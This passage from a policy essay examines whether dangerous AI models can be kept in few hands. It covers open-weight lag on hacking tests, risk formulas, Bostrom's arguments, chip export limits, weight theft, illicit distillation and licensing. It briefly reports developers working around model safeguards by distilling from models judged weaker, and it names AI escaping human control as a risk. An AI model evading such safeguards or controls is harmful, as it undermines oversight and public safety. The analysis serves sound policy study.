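| AISI's simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more |
| CAISI's nine tests | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Part of the reason is that some tests are public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern. It compared when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each of a series of scores. Open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Both lags had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which conflicts with AISI's finding for hacking.

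Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. Private tests, however, can make the lag look too long. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a faulty installation can lower the score. CAISI checked for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests, which would exaggerate the lag too. Even so, private results are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

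Distillation may raise some scores more than others, because a student model has no exploits to learn from if the closed model refuses to write them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits. That explanation is plausible but unproven. GLM-5.3's progress suggests that a developer can fix such a weakness within months.

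Release dates also don't show when a company first had a capability. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Raschka counts only publicly available models and acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The leading developers are therefore further ahead than the lag between release dates suggests. If they spend longer on safety testing before a release, that lag shrinks even though open-weight developers are no faster.

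Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting the best out of a model, for instance with better instructions, tools or further training. AISI made no special effort to do this and believes it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. An attacker with the weights can keep training a model for one purpose. When V4 Pro declined a task, AISI asked again a few times, so refusals were hardly an obstacle.

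### Who can use the model, and whether attacks follow

The headline figures measure the lag until someone publishes the weights, but few people have the hardware to run a model as large as K3. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so the lag is longer for someone working at home.

Renting computing power is easier than buying it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment with GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla had published fixes for security flaws but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing each, which most criminals could afford.

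But this was a controlled experiment, and its scores don't measure how many attacks happen. A real attacker also has to choose a victim, avoid detection and profit from the break-in. A long lag also doesn't mean that open-weight models are safe, since an attacker may need only a fixed level of capability that these models already have. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities, so we can't use the lag of four to seven months in hacking to predict when an open-weight model will be able to help someone make a pathogen.

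## The case for keeping dangerous models in few hands

Open-weight models now match the hacking ability of closed ones within months. Supporters of lasting nonproliferation argue that governments must stop the most dangerous abilities from spreading, because some capabilities could enable mass harm, some people would use them that way, defences may fail, and nobody can recall a published model. Toner rejects this conclusion, but agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them.

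### The four premises

AI could let small groups do damage that once only states could do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack in which hackers switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes. The power surges could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. A pathogen could be far worse because it reproduces, so a small release can become a pandemic. By April 2025, some leading models without safeguards beat experts on many virology tests, though answering questions is easier than growing a virus.

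Some people would use such abilities. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei worries most about disturbed people without skills, because AI might help them the most and their behaviour is hard to predict.

Defences may fail because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a new pathogen takes to spread. Power grids and water plants often run outdated software for years because they can't shut down for an update or because its maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software such as Chrome, which is updated frequently.

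Under the fourth premise, a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't undo publishing one too early. Waiting has drawbacks too, so this difference favours delay only if the possible harm from release is very large. Hendrycks and colleagues limit their case accordingly, to technologies that favour attackers and whose harm could grow into a catastrophe. They consider restriction debatable if the harm would stay local.

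### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that N people or organisations hold a dangerous model, and that each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that a given holder does not is 1−p. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1−p)^N

| Holders | Total risk if p is 1 in 10,000 | Total risk if p is 1 in a million |
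|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of holders, N, times the risk from each, p. If the number of holders grew from 100 to 10,000, each would have to become a hundred times safer to keep the total risk at 1 percent. Risk also accumulates over time. If p is 0.01 percent per year, 100 holders over ten years run the same 9.5 percent risk as 1,000 holders over one year, so keeping a model in few hands postpones the danger without removing it.

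These values of p are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The formula also assumes every holder is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 10 of 10,000 holders each have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is 65 percent. A rule that excluded 9,000 of the harmless holders but none of the ten would leave that risk unchanged. Companies obey rules more readily than terrorists do, so a restriction could greatly reduce the number of holders while barely reducing the danger.

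The risks aren't independent either. If a model's instructions for making a weapon work for one group, they will probably work for others, and if they contain a fatal mistake, extra holders add no danger. Suppose there is an even chance that p is zero for everyone and an even chance that it is 2 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the risk with 10,000 holders drops from 63 to 43 percent. Imitation has the opposite effect, since one successful attack may give other people the idea.

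The formula's largest omission is that holders can also defend. If many of the new holders are hospitals and software companies that use the model to fix their own weaknesses, p falls as N rises. The formula doesn't show whether p falls fast enough to offset the rise in N.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

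To show how a technology could destroy civilisation, Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this could hardly keep it secret, because persuading colleagues not to publish related work would mean telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. Destroying civilisation this way would take hundreds of bombs, but the bombers wouldn't need to cooperate. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity.

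Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People and governments also have widely varying motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

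A technology can be hard to use and still be a black ball. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend that year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years. An AI model could therefore be intolerably dangerous even if most of its users could do nothing terrible with it.

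Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to use such technologies to devastate civilisation, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would require. It might be one or a million, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, the risk therefore falls by 0.3/3, or 10 percent, and if it covers six, by 5 percent. By the same logic, halving the number of people with access to a dangerous model achieves little, so a restriction has to cut that number many times over to reduce the risk substantially.

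Yet Bostrom doubts that secrecy or limits on access can solve the problem permanently, because others will rediscover the information and the materials may already be everywhere. He thinks these restrictions are more useful early on, when a technology still requires specialist skills and equipment. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could then reduce the risk for several years while governments prepare other measures.

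Bostrom thinks lasting protection would take far more effective policing and global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone and software monitors the feeds for preparations for mass murder. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots stay in power, and he doesn't say whether it would be worth having. Once a dangerous model can run on an ordinary computer, anyone who wants to permanently prevent its spread also has to decide whether to accept that kind of surveillance.

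### The least cautious developer decides

A model can also reach dangerous people through a developer who means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which each member can take some action alone and wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each member judges the benefit independently and some overestimate it, so the most optimistic member's judgement determines whether the action is taken.

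Suppose several developers each have a model they could publish, and publishing has a value to society of V. Each developer estimates V with some random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Let V be −1, so publishing is harmful, and let the errors be independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one does so is 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten. This happens even though no developer is reckless or selfish and their estimates are right on average. One such mistake is enough to spread a model from a few companies to everyone with suitable hardware.

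In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this did more harm than good. They are more confident that Thomas Austin did harm when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

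Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence or hold a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines. Someone who can't consult the others can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, a developer should publish only if it estimates the value of publishing at above 0.54 when there are two developers, or above 1 when there are four.

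AI companies only partly fit the model of the unilateralist's curse. They see many of the same test results, so their errors overlap, which weakens the curse. But they also gain customers and influence by publishing, and a rule for altruists doesn't address that incentive. The curse can also make AI harder to restrict. When every member of a group has to agree, the most pessimistic one decides, so one government's mistaken refusal could block a treaty on AI.

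Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. It would probably have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. I would not count past leaks alone as evidence for either side, because few of them could have killed millions of people.

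### Deterring states and disarming terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to keep powerful AI from China. To deter rival states, they rely on the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a project seemed likely to give its owner lasting dominance or to escape control, other states might first spy on it, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort use missiles. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. The threat can keep the peace only if each side knows what would provoke the other, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on steps of escalation and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary data centres.

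Deterrence influences what a state wants to do because a state has cities, power stations and data centres to lose. A cult that hopes for the end of the world may not care about retaliation, and if it runs a downloaded model on rented chips, it has no giant data centre to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit what terrorists and small rogue states are able to do. Bostrom similarly argues that if only one in a million actors would use a weapon, the world can tolerate a handful of holders but not millions. He sees a different danger with great powers, whose leaders might strike first out of fear even if their motives are normal.

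The two problems also call for different levels of security. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to protect weights from a superpower's spies. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and expelling them would send their talent abroad. Keeping out terrorists and ideologically motivated employees is easier. Companies could vet staff more thoroughly and give fewer of them access to the weights.

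To keep chips from rogue actors, sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check that owners still had the chips. A chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country. Public models could check users' identities so that verified virologists could still get help with pathogens when other users could not. Some people would get around each of these controls.

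Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate on keeping dangerous models in few hands because none of them benefits from a terrorist with a pandemic virus. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia for the same reason.

Open release makes the two problems harder to separate. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, terrorists gained access to a near-frontier model even though China had made no bid for dominance that the United States could have deterred. A threat to bomb data centres over a public download would hardly be credible. Keeping models from terrorists therefore depends on a rival's companies restraining themselves. This is possible, since Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 only months earlier.

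Having few developers might also help prevent loss of control, because a small group can more easily agree to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause, since armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You have reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Two governments that trusted each other could therefore both prefer to wait. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint tends to concentrate power. That is also the main drawback of keeping dangerous models in few hands, since the few who hold them could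 abuse them.

### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for nonproliferation. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group had ever acquired one. Bostrom partly credits treaties, but adds that humanity was lucky that bombs are hard to make. Each one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

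Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* why nuclear material is comparatively easy to control. Intelligence agencies can spot reactors, centrifuges and fuel crossing a border. A country can generate nuclear power without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can enforce limits on both activities without stopping civilian power. AI models have no similar separation between civilian and weapons use, because a system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. Model weights are a file that anyone can copy, and their uses are mostly civilian. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

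In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have uses throughout the economy. They argue that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a good objection to the nuclear comparison when the concern is rivalry between states. It is weaker when the concern is terrorism, because a model that can guide a novice through one missing step might make an attack possible.

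Critics of the nuclear analogy object mainly that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a few suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Supporters reply that advanced chips are also scarce and physical. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero criticize the analogy but accept this part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the computing power used to train models has a correlation of over 95 percent with their performance.

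Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have already taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The correlation doesn't refute the point about algorithms because, as Toner objects, a given capability can still become cheaper to develop.

Chips also differ from uranium because a thief who steals a model's weights can skip the training run that chip controls are meant to prevent. Every bomb needs its own uranium, even if the builder has stolen the design.

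In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They point out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with uranium as a bottleneck.

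Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use. Someone with one sample of a pathogen can grow more, just as someone with one copy of a model's weights can make more. Governments and laboratories respond by vetting staff, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping the most dangerous instructions out of print. But once someone publishes such instructions, others can exploit them indefinitely, so this precedent supports caution before releasing a model but offers little help afterward.

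## What each control can hold back, and where it leaks

The case for keeping dangerous models in few hands depends on someone being able to keep them there. Governments and developers have five main ways to try: limiting chip exports, guarding weights against theft, stopping rivals from distilling a model, requiring tests or a licence before release, and banning companies from using or hosting open-weight models.

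### Chip export limits

American export rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment limit how large a model Chinese developers can train and how many copies they can run. The rules have little effect on a small group, which can rent the few dozen chips it needs to run a published model.

Some of the best evidence on the chip gap comes from satellite images. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is among the country's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat they could remove and worked out how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts, and three of them were already running. Cottier and Bye used estimates of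 Huawei's chip sales to calculate that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs.

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Cottier and Bye count a 910C as about 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5. Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

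The gap in production is also large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic, and expects that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Huawei can't meet demand at home and has put off selling its AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

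Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only a ninth of the computing power.

Other Chinese chipmakers are improving too. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. Those are the company's own results, and the H200 is older than Nvidia's B200. A fast chip also helps China much less if the factories can make only a few.

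Chinese developers can get around the limits by renting chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote use at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals about twelve Horingers. But a government can end a rental more easily than it can retrieve a smuggled chip, because the chips stay in a data centre whose owner it can order to cut off a customer. To do that, it has to know who the customer is. ChinaTalk argues that the United States can't enforce its existing policies, or learn how people circumvent them, without identity checks similar to those banks carry out.

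Smugglers also supply chips, though it is hard to say how many. Amodei calls the smuggling "rampant" in the statement Anthropic published in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

The largest leak could be legal chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States allowed the sale of three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

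The chip limits have so far held back China's computing capacity much more than the quality of its best models, which are only months behind. Rented chips, distillation and better algorithms help explain the difference, and some critics add that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. A shortage of chips still matters to a state that wants to run thousands of copies of a model for its army or research laboratories.

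### Guarding weights against theft

A developer that guards its weights well forces a rival to pay for its own training run. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes stealing them difficult but possible. Because the files are so large, a company can slow a theft by capping the speed at which data leaves the computers that store them. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about four weeks to copy three terabytes.

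Such a cap does not protect methods, which Toner notes may fit into a single sentence. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding copied large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The conviction may deter other employees, but it came more than two years after the theft and could not undo anything people had already learned from the material.

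In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. The stolen data did not include a model, but it was about as large as a frontier model's weights would be. Toner also cites a 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND that found many security improvements AI companies could make immediately. Resisting more sophisticated attackers would take significant long-term investment, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can keep out a superpower's spies at all.

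Even perfect security would protect a capability only until another developer published a model with the same ability. For hacking, other developers have recently taken four to seven months to do so.

### Limits on distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights, but much distillation is routine. Toner notes that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics often train research models on the outputs of commercial ones. Companies mostly accept the academic use if the researchers don't build a commercial competitor.

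Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission. Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, ran the largest such campaign it has measured. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. The operators sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning, especially on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that it also used Claude to help build its training systems.

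Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes an earlier letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. If that count is comparable to the later total, more than 120 million exchanges followed, so the campaign grew even after Anthropic had noticed it.

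These are a competitor's allegations, based on records that outsiders can't inspect, but American security agencies support the general charge. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named Alibaba and five other Chinese companies in a joint warning about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

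This traffic is hard to tell from normal use. At the peak of the alleged campaign, accounts averaged about 860 requests a day, which a company's programming software could easily send, and the requests were often ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network, tries to trace the network to an organisation and makes users it suspects verify their identity. Even then, some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

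Distillation is nearly impossible to separate from ordinary use when the questions come from real users. Uren describes a grey market in which resellers register accounts in bulk, get round identity checks and sell access to students, professors and programmers in China for up to 90 percent less than the official price. Some can charge so little because they also sell records of the conversations to companies that train models. A student who asks for help with a program isn't trying to distill anything, and Anthropic can't tell from the request that a developer will later buy the transcript for that purpose. Toner warns that stricter measures would probably block legitimate customers too.

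Better safeguards can still make a particular model a less attractive target, but one developer's safeguards may not stop a capability from spreading. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil hacking ability from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker.

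The law offers American companies limited help. Distilling a competitor's model breaks the terms of service, but that is a breach of contract by a company overseas. Kevin Wolf, a former US official who ran export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API, the interface that programs use, "is not exporting the model". However, the June 2026 directive against Anthropic treated access to a hosted model as an export, on a legal basis that lawyers dispute. Wolf mentioned one possible change, the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring remote access under export controls.

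The US government could instead punish the companies. Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States, so penalties could hurt it. But Uren says the government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June and held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. He doubts it will risk the wider relationship over distillation.

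Nobody outside these companies knows how much a successful crackdown on distillation would slow them. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign, and Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation helps a good deal with programming and reasoning. They also suggest that a distilled model can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by blocking only dangerous questions.

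### Testing and licensing before release

A government can keep an open-weight model from spreading only until it is released. Under a testing rule, assessors would measure what the model can do and compare the results with set limits. Under a licensing rule, the developer would also need permission to publish. Either rule could apply to a closed model too, but the developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or withdraw access after release.

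President Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not make such tests compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and argues that a frontier model, like an airliner, should have to pass technical tests because a badly designed one could kill many people.

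AI testing is less mature than aviation inspection. Aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations, whereas AI assessors still disagree about what score counts as dangerous. OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI specified how to override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Policymakers would have to develop most of these themselves.

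Amodei went further in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would cover a gap in release testing, which can't catch a model that escapes human control while its developer is still using it privately. Toner similarly wants companies to disclose how far they have automated their own research. She thinks an auditor could check sensitive information at a company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, so companies couldn't use trade secrets as an excuse to keep the government uninformed.

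Open-weight models are harder to test because other people can retrain them after the models pass. Post-training alone gave GLM-5.3 its advantage over GLM-5.2 in hacking, and anyone with the skill and enough chips could attempt something similar with published weights. Assessors would have to estimate what a determined attacker could turn the model into, and allow a wide margin for error.

The larger gap is jurisdiction. An American testing rule could stop an American company from publishing a model and require tests before a foreign model is sold in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese company from posting the weights on a Chinese website. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published it, but had no power to stop the release. Amodei accepts in his July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need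 the Chinese government's support. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, since a pandemic would also threaten China. An agreement on hacking tools seems less likely, because both governments use them.

### China's draft export controls

China has begun to build its own licensing system. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model on the developer's servers, though the developer might need a licence to install a copy abroad.

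The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, because neither Beijing nor Washington can recall Kimi K3. For future models, the licensing will change little if officials only record each release. But if they test for dangerous capabilities and sometimes refuse a licence, China could stop a Chinese model before publication, which no American rule can do.

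China's commerce ministry said that one aim of its export rules is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The government could also use the rules to protect Chinese companies' secrets or gain leverage in trade talks, and neither use requires it to hold back models that would help terrorists. Developers must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, although the list is not yet final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

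### Bans on using or hosting open-weight models

Once a model is public, a government can still forbid companies to use it or offer it to customers. Companies are easy to regulate because they have offices, bank accounts and auditors. A cloud provider advertises the models it hosts, so an inspector can find a forbidden one by reading the price list. The threat of a fine would be enough to make most companies comply.

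Nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded Kimi K3, and each of them can make more copies without telling anyone. To recall the model, a government would have to search private computers in its own country and persuade every other government to do the same. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

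Amodei objects that a ban on business use would miss the people who pose the threat, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. It would also take cheap models away from businesses and shield American developers, including his own company, Anthropic, from competition. His opposition is more credible because Anthropic would probably profit from a ban.

A hosting ban could do slightly more good than a ban on use, because most people who want to run K3 have to rent the chips. If American and allied cloud companies refused to run it, a criminal without enough chips would need a host elsewhere or a provider that doesn't check what its customers install. Finding one would delay an amateur somewhat but a professional very little. As smaller models catch up with K3, even amateurs would be able to run a comparable model without a host.

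In the United States, restrictions on weights may also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether the amendment protects weights. Researchers publish and study them, but nobody can read trillions of numbers as a programmer reads code, and most people download them to get a working tool.

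In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. In other licensing cases, courts have required the government to decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt review by a judge. Such safeguards would make it harder for officials to delay an application for months. A ban on hosting may be easier to defend than a ban on publishing, because the government could argue that it is regulating a commercial service while leaving people free to share the file.

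### Controls and dangers

| Control | Small-group misuse | Rival states | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export limits | Little effect, since a small group can rent chips and run a published model | The strongest of the five, though weakened by foreign rentals, smuggling and licensed sales | May slow China's developers but not the American ones at the frontier |
| Guarding weights | Useful until someone publishes an equally capable model | Raises the cost of theft but may not stop a major intelligence agency | Keeps a thief from running the model without its developer's safeguards |
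| Limits on distillation | May delay dangerous open-weight models by an unknown amount | May widen the American lead, but Chinese companies have other ways to catch up | Little effect, except to slow the spread of copies that lack the original's safeguards |
| Testing or licensing before release | Potentially strong, but only for developers that the rule covers | No effect on a model that a rival army keeps secret | Useful if it also covers training and private use |
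| Bans on using or hosting open-weight models | Inconvenience amateurs who need rented chips | Almost no effect on what a rival can build | Almost no effect, since private copies remain |

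## When restriction becomes futile

In June 2026, a US export directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company disabled both for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). A day later, Z.ai published a large open-weight model (The Strategist, *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*). That model, GLM-5.2, was weaker than Anthropic's best, so the order still kept some abilities from foreigners. But for everything GLM-5.2 could do, the order delayed foreign access by a day at most, and every Anthropic customer who relied on Fable or Mythos lost access to them.

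A restriction is futile when the delay it produces is too short to justify its drawbacks. The delay is how much later a capability spreads with the restriction than without it. The drawbacks include the legitimate uses people lose, the money spent on enforcement and the powers the government acquires. A six-month delay may be justified if one company only has to postpone a release, but not if inspectors have to search private computers. The same restriction can be worthwhile when a capability is new and futile two years later.

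### What makes a restriction fail

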